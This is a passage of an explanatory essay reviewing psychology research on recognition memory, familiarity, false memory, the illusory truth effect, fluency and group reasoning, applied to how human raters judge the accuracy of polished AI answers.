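| Words, heard | 37.5 | 86% | 142.5 |
| Words, read | 24.5 | 84% | 134.5 |
| Nonsense syllables | 11.3 | 62% | 48.5 |

The advantage remains after the correction for all four materials, but its size depends on the debatable assumption that people either have a memory or lack it. Standing's method makes this assumption, and by it the students who saw 10,000 pictures had retained about 6,600 of them. In signal detection theory, memories vary in strength, and the students' score of 83% gives a d′ of about 1.35, which measures how much more familiar the old pictures tended to feel than the new ones. It then makes little sense to ask how many pictures the students had retained.

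### Pennies, monuments and bicycles

The difficulty of a recognition test also depends on which lures the experimenters choose. *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye* (2017) reports an experiment in which 40 people tried to recognise objects they had glimpsed without attending to them. After correction for guessing, they remembered 47.5% of the objects when the lure was a different kind of object, 24.8% when it was another object of the same kind, and 20.0% when it was the same object in another state (such as a box with its lid closed instead of open). They had presumably stored much the same information in each case. Standing notes that the one clear example of truly poor memory for pictures at the time came from researchers who had deliberately made the pictures easy to confuse.

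In 1979, Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams asked 20 people to draw from memory both sides of the American penny, an object they had seen thousands of times. Participants drew a feature in the right place only 39% of the time, as Marmie, Rully and Healy (1993) report in *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Unstudied U.S. Coins*. When Marmie and colleagues repeated the test with 16 students, the figure was 28%.

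Nickerson and Adams also tested recognition by showing people 15 drawings of a penny, only one of which was correct. A little over 40% chose the right one, according to *how well do you know the penny*, a post by a sports blogger called iceman. Guessing would have given about 7%, so people did know something about the penny. But Standing's four participants had found a picture among 32 with 92% accuracy after seeing it once for two seconds. Much of the difference is probably because the wrong answers in the penny test were all pennies too.

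They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Standing's participants were trying to remember the pictures, and hardly anyone tries to remember a penny. Marmie and colleagues also gave students one minute to study an old dime that most of them had probably never seen. The students drew the dime better than the penny, which they had seen for years without studying it, even when they had to wait a week before drawing the dime.

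*Incidental visual memory and metamemory for a famous monument* (Montoro and Ruiz, 2022) found something similar with the Puerta de Alcalá, a large ornamental gate in Madrid. Only 16% of participants drew it correctly, while 45% picked it out of four pictures. If those who didn't know guessed at random, about 27% recognised it and another 18% guessed correctly. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average confidence was 52 for recall and 80 for recognition.

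People can spend a coin without knowing which way its head faces, so poor memory for pennies may not generalise to more useful knowledge. A bicycle is a better test, because it won't work with its parts in the wrong places. In *The science of cycology*, Lawson (2006) gave 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. For each part, they then chose which of four pictures showed its usual position. In the drawings, Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair the bicycle, such as running the chain around both wheels, since the chain would then have to stretch whenever the rider turned.

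In this group, 44% made at least one such mistake in the drawing and 40% chose at least one wrong picture. Seeing the correct design hardly helped. Before testing another 94 people, Lawson told them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a bicycle steers. Their error rates were even higher, which Lawson attributes mainly to a difference in who took part.

| Participants | Mistake in drawing | Mistake in choosing |
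| --- | --- | --- |
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% |
| 94 non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 16% | 12% |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% |

People made more errors choosing a picture of the frame than drawing it. In the first group, 12% drew it wrongly but 26% chose a wrong picture, and in the second group the figures were 23% and 46%. This may be partly because Lawson counted every wrong choice as an error but only serious mistakes in the drawings. Some people may also have accepted a frame they would never have thought of drawing. If so, a lure can introduce a wrong idea as well as hide the right answer.

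The experts did far better than the others on both tests, so the tests were not impossibly hard. People who could look at a real bicycle did about as well as the experts, even though they knew no more about bicycles than the first group. This suggests that letting raters look things up may matter more than telling them to think carefully, though copying from a bicycle in the room is much easier than checking most claims in an AI answer.

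### Remembering a word and judging an answer

Signal detection theory applies to raters as well as to memory tests because it covers any decision based on an impression that varies in strength. A rater who reads a short history of a town gets an impression of how good it is. Good histories usually make a better impression than bad ones, but the two overlap, so the rater has to decide how strong an impression must be to accept a history as good. Someone who knows which histories are accurate can then count the rater's hits and false alarms and calculate d′ in the usual way.

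Developers train reward models with a formula close to the one for choosing between two items, but it uses the difference between the two answers' scores in place of d′.

A single value of d′ can hide differences in how well a rater detects different kinds of flaws. A rater may be very good at telling clear prose from muddled prose but no better than chance at telling right dates from wrong ones. Their d′ for histories of towns will then depend on whether the bad histories in the test are muddled or inaccurate.

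Memory experiments may also underestimate how well raters can judge answers. People taking a memory test can't look back at the list, but raters can look up a date or redo a calculation instead of relying on an impression, if they have time and think to do it.

Without such a check, raters are in a worse position than people taking a memory test. Someone who has studied a word can match the word on the test to a memory of it, but a rater has usually never seen the answer before. A local historian may know enough to recognise the dates in a local history, but most raters have only a general sense of what such a history should sound like.

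Familiarity is good evidence that someone studied a word in a memory experiment, because studying the word made it feel familiar. The truth of a statement has no such link to how familiar it feels. A popular myth about the town may feel familiar because people keep repeating it, and a recent discovery in its archives may sound unlikely even though it is true.

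## What makes a wrong answer feel right?

A rater who doesn't look anything up has to judge an answer by the impression it makes. Psychologists know a good deal about where such impressions come from, partly because they can create misleading ones in the laboratory. In their experiments, people have mistaken names from a telephone book for the names of celebrities, and have clearly remembered hearing words that nobody said.

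### Familiarity and recollection

You see a man on the bus and feel sure you know him, but can't think where from. He is the butcher, and you have only seen him in his shop. *Parallel effects of processing fluency and positive affect on familiarity-based recognition decisions* (Duke, Fiacconi and Köhler, 2014) uses this example, from the psychologist George Mandler, to introduce two kinds of recognition. Familiarity is a feeling of having met something before, without recalling when or where. Recollection is remembering details of the earlier encounter, such as the shop and the apron.

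Many psychologists think familiarity and recollection are two separate processes. Huang and Shanks (2021) report in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* that supporters of this view generally agree that familiarity is faster and that the two work independently. Most also assume that familiarity varies in strength, while recollection either succeeds or fails. To tell them apart, experimenters ask people who recognise a word whether they "remember" seeing it or simply "know" that it was on the list. Some patients with amnesia recognise words as well as other people do but are worse at saying where they encountered them, as if they had lost recollection but kept familiarity.

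Other psychologists think a single graded signal is enough, with one criterion for saying "know" and a higher one for saying "remember". People who only "know" a word can still say where they saw it more often than chance, which is hard to explain if knowing and remembering are strictly separate. In Huang and Shanks's experiments, words gradually became clear on a screen. People identified a word sooner when they could also say correctly how it had first appeared, so ease of reading and memory for details went together. John Wixted and Laura Mickes propose a compromise that keeps two processes but makes both graded, with confidence depending on their sum. On this account, the butcher can feel very familiar even though no details come to mind.

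On all of these competing accounts, people, including raters, can feel confident without being able to say why. Details can correct a misleading feeling, but only if they come to mind.

### Mistaking ease for memory

One explanation of familiarity is that people infer it from how easily they process something. Reading a word once makes it easier to read the next time, so ease is a reasonable sign of an earlier encounter. But a word can also be easy to read for other reasons, and people may then wrongly attribute the ease to having seen it before, which psychologists call misattribution.

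Jacoby and Whitehouse tested the idea in 1989. People studied a list of words and then took a recognition test, in which a word flashed up just before each test word. Sometimes it was the same word ("dog" before "dog") and sometimes a different one ("house" before "dog"). When the flash lasted 50 milliseconds and people said they hadn't noticed it, a matching flash made them more likely to say the test word had been on the list, whether or not it had. The flash carried no information about the list and presumably just made the word easier to read.

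The effect depended on people not knowing its cause. *Conceptual fluency increases recollection* reports that when the first word stayed on the screen for longer, or the experimenters told people about it, a matching word made them less likely to say yes. They apparently attributed the ease to the first word and discounted that ease too much.

It is doubtful that people were unaware of the short flashes. *Awareness, False Recognition, and the Jacoby-Whitehouse Effect* reports the same pattern of results, but people in that study did far better than chance at telling whether the two words matched. Misattribution could still explain the results, because someone can see a flash without realising that it made a word feel familiar.

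Duke and colleagues repeated the procedure with faces. Among participants who were poor at detecting the flashed face, sensitivity (d′) was 0.74 whether the flash showed the same face or a scrambled image. But their criterion for judgements based on familiarity fell from 0.66 to 0.53, so they had only become more lenient. This evidence is fairly weak because the study had only 39 usable participants and found no effect across the whole group. The illusion shrinks when people have more distinctive memories to rely on. *Distinctive encoding reduces the Jacoby-Whitehouse illusion* (Gallo, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2008) found that flashes misled people less about words they had studied with a picture than about words studied with a recording.

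### Famous overnight

In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (Jacoby, Brown and colleagues, 1989), students read aloud 40 names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, after learning that none of them was famous. They then judged which names were famous in a list that mixed these 40 with new ones and those of moderately famous people, such as the runner Roger Bannister. One group of 12 did this immediately and another group of 12 a day later.

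| Names of people who were not famous | Called famous immediately | Called famous a day later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | 21% | 8% |
| Read once | 12% | 16% |
| Read four times | 3% | 8% |

In the immediate test, reading a name helped, because students could remember that it came from the list and therefore wasn't famous. A day later, having read a name once doubled the chance that they would call it famous, because it still felt familiar but they often no longer knew why. The share of these names called famous rose from 12% in the immediate test to 16% a day later. That rise understates the effect, because the students who came back the next day were also stricter and called far fewer of the new names famous.

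In a second experiment, Jacoby and colleagues produced the error without a day's delay by using a longer list, of 150 names. Sixteen students who only judged fame called 38% of the names they had read famous, and 32% of the new ones. Another 16 also had to say, after each judgement, whether the name had been on the list. They called 20% of the names they had read famous, and 23% of the new ones. The extra question made them more cautious in general, but they also no longer called names they had read famous more often than new ones. The first group could presumably have remembered the list just as well if they had tried. Jacoby and colleagues conclude that remembering where something came from is a separate act, which people often don't perform unless the situation calls for it.

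Distraction makes it harder to remember where a familiar claim came from. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989), students who read non-famous names with divided attention were much worse at recognising them later, but having read the names still made the students more likely to judge them famous. Similarly, a rater who skims one answer while thinking about the next could later find a claim familiar without remembering that it came from an unreliable answer.

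### The missing word

Recollection protects people from error in these experiments, but it can also be false. In a procedure that James Deese devised in 1959, people hear a list of words related to a missing word, such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream" for "sleep". Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read six such 12-word lists to 36 students. The students wrote down the words they remembered from each list and were told not to guess. They wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list, and any other wrong word for only 14%.

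They then took a recognition test. The last column of the table shows d′ for each kind of lure, calculated from their average hit rate and the false-alarm rate for that lure.

| Words on the test | Students said "old" | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the lists | 86% | |
| Unrelated to the lists | 2% | 3.1 |
| Weakly related to a list | 21% | 1.9 |
| The missing word | 84% | 0.1 |

The students seemed to have excellent memories when tested with unrelated lures, but in the same test they could hardly tell the missing words from words they had heard. They were sure they had heard the missing word 58% of the time, compared with 75% for words that were on the lists.

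In a second experiment, with longer lists, another 30 students recalled the missing word for 55% of the lists. After trying to recall a list, they later accepted its missing word 81% of the time, and usually said that they remembered hearing it. After doing arithmetic instead, they accepted it 72% of the time. Trying to remember had therefore strengthened the false memory along with the true ones. When students had not heard the related list, they accepted the same words only 16% of the time.

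Roediger and McDermott suggest that the related words bring "sleep" to mind, perhaps without people noticing, and that people later mistake their own thought for something they heard. Deese had found that people falsely recalled a missing word more often when the words on its list tended to make them think of it. Some of Deese's lists produced no errors, and Roediger and McDermott chose six that had produced them especially often. One student remarked that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word. She never falsely recalled one, and the researchers replaced her results with another student's.

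A language model learns to write what fits the context, so its mistakes may often be more like "sleep" in a list about beds than like an unrelated word. In a history of a port town, an invented customs house seems to belong among the real harbour, warehouses and shipyards. A rater who knows a lot about ports may find it especially plausible. This is only an analogy, because the rater has to judge whether the customs house existed, not whether they have heard of it before.

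### From familiar to true

Ease can also affect what people believe. In a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher and colleagues, people judged statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false. They judged more statements two and four weeks later, some new and some repeated. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is again misattribution, in which repetition makes a statement easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

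*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), the newest large review, combines 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants. On average, repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The increase was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but this gap was not statistically significant once the reviewers allowed for other differences between the studies. Results varied a lot between studies, and most studies raised some concern about bias, mainly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance.

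Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements*, registered their plans in advance. They asked 296 Americans how interesting they found 36 false statements, then had them rate the truth of these and 36 new ones on a six-point scale. Repetition raised the average rating of false trivia from 2.80 to 2.95, and that of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91. These effects, 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations, are real but far too small to make most people believe something they had firmly rejected. But Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that they seemed truer the more often people had seen them.

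Raters may see the same claim many times. If a contractor ranks nine answers from one model to the same request, and six give the same wrong date, the contractor reads that date six times. Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition was no smaller when a later statement kept the meaning but changed the words. The contractor could also reasonably treat the agreement as evidence that the date is right, but answers from the same model may share a mistake.

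### When people know better

Repetition may affect how people judge a statement even when they know the answer. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes an experiment, reported by Lisa Fazio and colleagues in 2015, in which people judged 176 statements. Half concerned facts that most people know, such as which ocean is the largest, and half concerned obscure ones, such as Billy the Kid's real surname. Half of each kind were repeated. The results suggested that people sometimes rely on how easy a statement is to process, even when they know enough to judge it correctly.

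Fazio and colleagues compared two models of what happens. In one, people consult their knowledge first and go by feeling only if they find nothing. In the other, the feeling comes first and sometimes stops them from consulting their knowledge at all. Let K be the chance that they find the answer when they look for it, F the chance that they say "true" because of the feeling, and G the chance that they say "true" when they have to guess. The two models then predict different rates of false alarms:

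Knowledge first: P(accepting a false statement) = (1 − K)F + (1 − K)(1 − F)G

Feeling first: P(accepting a false statement) = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose that K is 60% and G is 50%, and that repetition raises F from zero to 20%.

| Invented example | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New statements | 80% | 20% |
| Repeated, knowledge first | 84% | 24% |
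| Repeated, feeling first | 84% | 36% |

The models make the same prediction for true statements. But if the feeling comes first, repetition increases acceptance of false statements much more, because people stop rejecting some statements they know are wrong. They become worse at telling true from false, as well as more willing to say "true".

The 2015 data fitted the feeling-first model better. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested both models again in three experiments. Their results also suggest that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false. But if people know different amounts about true and false statements, repetition may only make them more willing to say "true", and Schmidt and Heck could not rule this out. So knowing the facts probably gives a rater only partial protection.

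People can also miss an error that has not been repeated to them. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", even though they knew that the Ark was Noah's. The mistake, now called the Moses illusion, is hard to notice because Moses is also an Old Testament figure with a story about water. People notice at once if the question names Richard Nixon instead. The question also directs attention to the number of animals and away from the name. A rater checking whether an answer explains the causes of a war may similarly fail to notice that a general it mentions had died before the war began.

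A sudden feeling of understanding can also mislead people. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) gave people statements that each contained a scrambled word. Those who solved the word puzzle with a sudden "aha" tended to rate the statement as truer, even when it was false, although solving the puzzle gave them no reason to believe it. When people solve a problem themselves, solutions that come with an "aha" are usually correct. A clear AI explanation might give a rater the same feeling about a wrong answer, but this experiment did not test that.

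### How much does polish matter?

A well-written answer is easy to read even if the rater has never seen its claims before. To study this kind of ease separately from repetition, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz changed only the colour of the print. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), 229 students judged whether 32 statements, each placing a city in a country, were true. They were more likely to call a statement true if its colour stood out clearly against the white background. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the average effect of repetition.

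The effect of easy reading on judgements of truth may be smaller still. In two online experiments, Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found that people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with earlier ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which the credibility of the source affected judgements of truth, but adding a picture that proved nothing did not.

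These studies therefore don't show that an attractive font makes raters believe falsehoods. But the polish of an AI answer comes mostly from clear sentences, suitable vocabulary and an order that makes each point easy to follow, and has little to do with fonts. Unlike print colour, clear writing may be evidence that a statement is true, because a person who understands a subject usually finds it easier to explain. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* makes a similar distinction, noting that a valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve more belief. Raters therefore have better reasons to trust clear writing than print colour, and may give it more weight.

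People seem to learn from experience to associate ease of reading with truth. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes an experiment in which Christian Unkelbach trained people on statements where the hard-to-read ones were usually true. Afterwards, they tended to judge hard-to-read statements as true. This suggests that ease feels like truth because the two usually go together, and that people could unlearn the association if they found out often enough that polished answers were wrong. Raters who never find out which answers were wrong don't get the chance to unlearn it.

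Ye and colleagues found that when people judged whether statements were true on first seeing them, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was 0.42 when people had first done an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were. But the benefit of judging truth first seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Telling people which statements were false worked much better, and on average made repeated statements seem less true than new ones. A rater who asks "Is this date right?" is therefore probably less likely to be misled than one who has only heard that AI models make mistakes, or who is asked which answer is more helpful.

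Knowing where the ease comes from should also help, as it did when Jacoby and Whitehouse's participants could see the flash. Raters know that AI models write well, but they can't easily tell how much of an answer's appeal comes from the writing rather than the content.

The experiments suggest that polish makes raters more willing to accept good and bad answers alike. How much harm this does depends on whether polished answers are still more likely to be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human writers produce 50 correct histories of towns and 50 with serious errors. Careful writers also tend to write well, so 40 of the correct histories are polished but only 10 of the flawed ones. A rater who knows nothing about the towns can do well without checking any dates by accepting every polished history and rejecting the rest, which gives a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

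Now suppose a model writes another 100 histories, half of them correct, and polishes 45 of each kind. The same rater accepts the polished ones, which are 90% of the correct histories and 90% of the wrong ones. Their hit rate has gone up, but their d′ has fallen from 1.68 to zero. Real raters also notice things other than polish, so their d′ would rarely fall all the way to zero. It should fall most for claims they can't check, because they have little besides the writing to judge those by.

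## Do people judge reasoning and ideas better than they produce them?

A rater who doesn't know whether an answer is right may still be able to follow the reasoning behind it. Psychologists have often studied this ability by giving problems to groups, where one member finds an answer and the others decide whether to accept it.

In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing A, 7, B and 4, and must say which ones they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. People working alone usually get such problems right 10–20% of the time. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that in a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 70–80% got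 the answer after discussing the problem in small groups. Perhaps people who can't find the answer recognise it when someone else finds it, or perhaps people think better together.

### One member who finds the answer

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, worked out how well a group would do if it succeeded whenever at least one member could solve the problem alone. If each of n members has a chance p of solving it, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

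P(group succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person solves the problem 30% of the time, the chance that all four people in a group fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The group therefore succeeds 76% of the time, even though no member has become better at finding answers. The formula is accurate only if the group adopts every correct solution that a member finds. If the group picked one member's answer at random, it would be right 30% of the time, the same as a person working alone. If it adopted the correct answer only when at least three members had found it, it would be right 8% of the time.

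Lorge and Solomon tested the formula on an experiment from about 20 years earlier, in which Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four.

| Puzzle | Solved alone | Formula's prediction for groups | Solved in groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three jealous husbands and their wives cross a river | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 |
| Three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 |
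| Moving a stack of discs (the Tower of Hanoi) | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 |

With only five groups, the results for the husbands and the discs are consistent with the formula but are weak evidence for it. The formula fails for the missionaries, which three groups solved although nobody had done so alone. Lorge and Solomon suggested that such puzzles have two stages, so one member can supply the first and another the second. If 15% of people could do both stages, 15% only the first and 15% only the second, a group of four would succeed 61% of the time, compared with 48% if one member had to do both. The 61% is close to the 60% that Shaw observed for the jealous husbands, but Lorge and Solomon chose the 15% figures to fit that result.

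### What makes a solution demonstrable?

Psychologists say "truth wins" when one member with the right answer is enough for a group to adopt it. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed four conditions for this, which together make a solution "demonstrable". The members must agree on a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic. They must have enough information, such as two equations to find two unknowns. Those who are wrong must understand the system well enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to show the others why.

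Arithmetic and logic puzzles usually meet all four conditions. So do Shaw's river crossings, because anyone can replay the moves and check that they follow the rules. A forecast of next year's sales does not, because the group lacks the information it needs, and neither does a dispute about which of two poems is better, because the readers may not share a standard. A question about a historical date has a correct answer, but a member who has never known the date has to look it up or take a colleague's word for it. Whether a solution is demonstrable also depends on the audience, since a mathematician may be able to demonstrate a proof to other mathematicians but not to a jury.

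The third condition requires that people can recognise a good answer, so it is partly true by definition that they recognise the solutions to demonstrable problems. Wentworth makes a similar complaint about appeals to P versus NP. The open question is how often ordinary people meet the condition.

People find it harder to recognise the truth when they have to infer a general rule from examples, because one example can refute a wrong rule but no number of examples can prove the right one. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* describes experiments in which groups given more time on such problems did as well as the best individuals, both at finding correct hypotheses and at avoiding implausible ones. But very few of the hypotheses that emerged only in the group were correct, so discussion was not a reliable source of new right answers.

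### How often does a good argument persuade?

Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested the effect of arguments without discussion. In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris attempted three short arithmetic puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people's intuition is 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. After answering each puzzle, the students read a short argument that another participant had given, printed on paper without any sign of how confident that person was, and could then change their answer.

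Trouche and colleagues later ran online experiments using a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

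| Puzzle and arguments | Wrong at first, switched to the right answer | Right at first, switched to the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Linda, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Linda, arguments for both sides | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| Linda, opposing argument picked at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

In the largest of these experiments, 19 of 185 people (about 10%) solved the Linda puzzle themselves. After reading a correct argument of one or two sentences, another 65 (35%) switched to the right answer, and all but three of them could explain it. Many more people could therefore recognise the solution than produce it, but the other 101 read the argument and kept their wrong answer.

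The people who switched were responding to the argument's logic. When Trouche and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by it. In the largest experiment, people who had been more confident in their wrong answer were at least as likely to give it up as those who had been less confident.

The zeros in the last column mean there were no false alarms, but the column covers only people who had already solved the puzzle. Trouche and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad argument would persuade someone who had no answer, and raters are often in that position. The bad arguments also came from people who were honestly mistaken, and nobody had tried to make the arguments as convincing as possible.

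The argument seems essential. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a counter-intuitive problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. When they could only show each other their answers, it spread little or not at all. In the Linda puzzle, the argument breaks the problem into two cases that most people can check, whereas the bare answer "yes" gives them nothing to check.

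Groups adopted correct answers more consistently when people talked face to face. Trouche and colleagues gave the Linda puzzle to Swiss students, first individually and then in groups of three to five. Alone, 22% of the students solved it, compared with 14 of the 22 groups (64%). The Lorge–Solomon formula gives 63% for groups of four, but the match is partly luck, because only 11 groups had a member who had already solved the puzzle. All 11 adopted that member's answer, and three other groups worked it out together. The researchers had excluded a group that rejected a member's correct answer on the defensible ground that a widow is neither married nor unmarried.

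Groups don't always adopt a correct answer that one of their members has found, even in arithmetic. Trouche and colleagues gave French ten-year-olds a puzzle modelled on one about a man who repeatedly buys and sells the same horse. Thirteen groups had a member who had worked out the right profit, but only eight adopted it, and confident children often persuaded their group to accept a wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, studied adults and found that confidence influenced groups more than correctness did. Part of the reason was that people who alone had the right answer, but weren't sure of it, tended not to speak up, which gave the others no chance to recognise it.

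### Rejecting one's own argument

People may be better at judging an argument when it isn't their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They asked 237 people online to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer that supposedly came from someone else. On one problem, the researchers swapped the two answers. A person who had chosen B might read that they had chosen D and that another participant had chosen B, with the person's own reasons presented as the other participant's.

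About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the argument was their own, and the researchers excluded them. The rest rejected their own argument 56% of the time. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. A second experiment gave similar figures, 69% and 43%. It also showed that people had been uncritical when they first wrote the arguments. When they were asked to justify a quick first answer, and allowed to change it, they changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

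People were more discriminating when they judged arguments than when they produced them, but they were still not very good judges. In the first experiment, they accepted 59% of the valid arguments and 34% of the invalid ones, a d′ of only about 0.6. Four in ten of those who had originally answered correctly gave up that answer when they thought it was someone else's.

The share of right answers also rose, from 41% to 62%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers had told everyone who was wrong that they had given the right answer, and everyone who was right that they had given a wrong one. If everyone had kept the answer attributed to them without reading the arguments, 59% would have been right. The better evidence is that people rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones, although the valid ones came from people who were better at the problem and may also have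 been better judges.

The exclusions also matter because people who had solved the problem were more likely to notice the trick and so be excluded. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the study, suggests that some of those who missed it may not have been paying much attention. The results therefore mainly describe the less able or less attentive half of the participants, and might be better for the other half.

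Trouche and colleagues interpret these results as part of a wider pattern, in which people examine an argument closely if they reject its conclusion but accept it with little scrutiny if they agree. In earlier experiments by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people were also worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when they agreed with the conclusion. Raters may therefore lose much of the advantage of judging someone else's work when an answer matches what they already believe.

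### Do weak performers recognise better work?

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that people often need the same skills to do something well as to tell whether it has been done well. The paper is famous for reporting that low scorers greatly overestimate themselves, but in the experiment most relevant here, participants marked other students' work.

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. A few weeks later, they invited back the bottom quarter and the top quarter, 36 people in all. Each of them looked at five other students' tests and estimated how many questions each student had answered correctly. The correlation between estimated and true scores averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. The weak students' estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong students' by about 1.8. Even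 after seeing better work, the weak students still believed they had done well, whereas the strong students raised their estimates of how they ranked.

This is direct evidence against a large recognition advantage in grammar, but the study's design made one unlikely to appear. For each question in the original test, students saw a sentence with part of it underlined and chose either to keep that part or to replace it with one of four rewordings. They were already judging sentences rather than writing them, so marking someone else's test meant answering the same questions again. It would have been fairer to have them write something and then judge better writing.

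Another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments supports their explanation more strongly, because they changed people's skill and measured the effect. Students took a test of ten Wason selection problems, and those in the bottom quarter solved almost none. Half of all the students then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems, and everyone marked which of their own answers they thought were right. Among the weakest students, those with training judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with only 3.5 for those without it. These untrained students did worse than chance because the misunderstanding that led them to a wrong answer also made it look right.

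### The statistical dispute

Critics have mainly attacked the claim about overconfidence. Suppose a student who usually gets 11 questions right has an unlucky day and gets 8. If the student guesses 11, they look overconfident, although they have judged their usual ability perfectly. People with unlucky scores are common in the bottom quarter, so that group will seem to overestimate itself even if everyone judges their own ability equally well. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. And if everyone guesses that they are somewhat above average, those at the bottom will be furthest off.

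Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replied that the pattern shrinks but remains when researchers rank people by a separate measure, such as their grades in earlier courses. Dunning also cites evidence that doesn't depend on ranking anyone. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the test, but only three of them realised it. After watching a video of themselves, 17 realised it, which was still fewer than half of those who had failed.

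Later that year, *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reported an experiment with a preregistered analysis. In it, 151 people chose which of two shapes completed a pattern and rated their confidence after each choice. Weaker performers were less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but they were also appropriately less confident, and they used the information they had about as efficiently as anyone else. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the well-known pattern of overestimation is a statistical artefact.

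McIntosh and Della Sala, whose article prompted Dunning's reply, agree with Dunning in expecting the poorest performers often to be the least able to tell their successes from their failures. They deny only that this makes such people deluded. The statistical criticism doesn't affect the marking experiment, because Kruger and Dunning selected the students by their earlier scores and then compared those students' estimates with other people's results. A rater who is weak in a subject will therefore probably be worse at judging answers in it, whether or not they are overconfident.

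### Picking the best idea

Many tasks have no demonstrable answer, such as choosing which of several new ideas to pursue. In 2006, Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe had people generate ideas, either in groups or alone, and then choose the best. People who worked alone and pooled their ideas produced more ideas than the groups did, and more original ones. But the ideas people chose were no better than the average of those they had produced. Later experiments by the same researchers suggested that people tend to prefer feasible ideas to original ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* reports a related finding by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues. People say they value creativity, but when they feel uncertain, a bias against creativity makes them worse at recognising creative ideas.

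Perhaps experts do better with work in their own field. In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to predict how much audiences would like new acts. Some were creators, who invent acts, and others were managers, who decide which acts go in a show. Each professional watched ten of more than 150 videos and predicted how much audiences would like, share and pay for the acts, according to Lee's (2016) account of the study for Stanford's business school. Berg compared these predictions with the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members.

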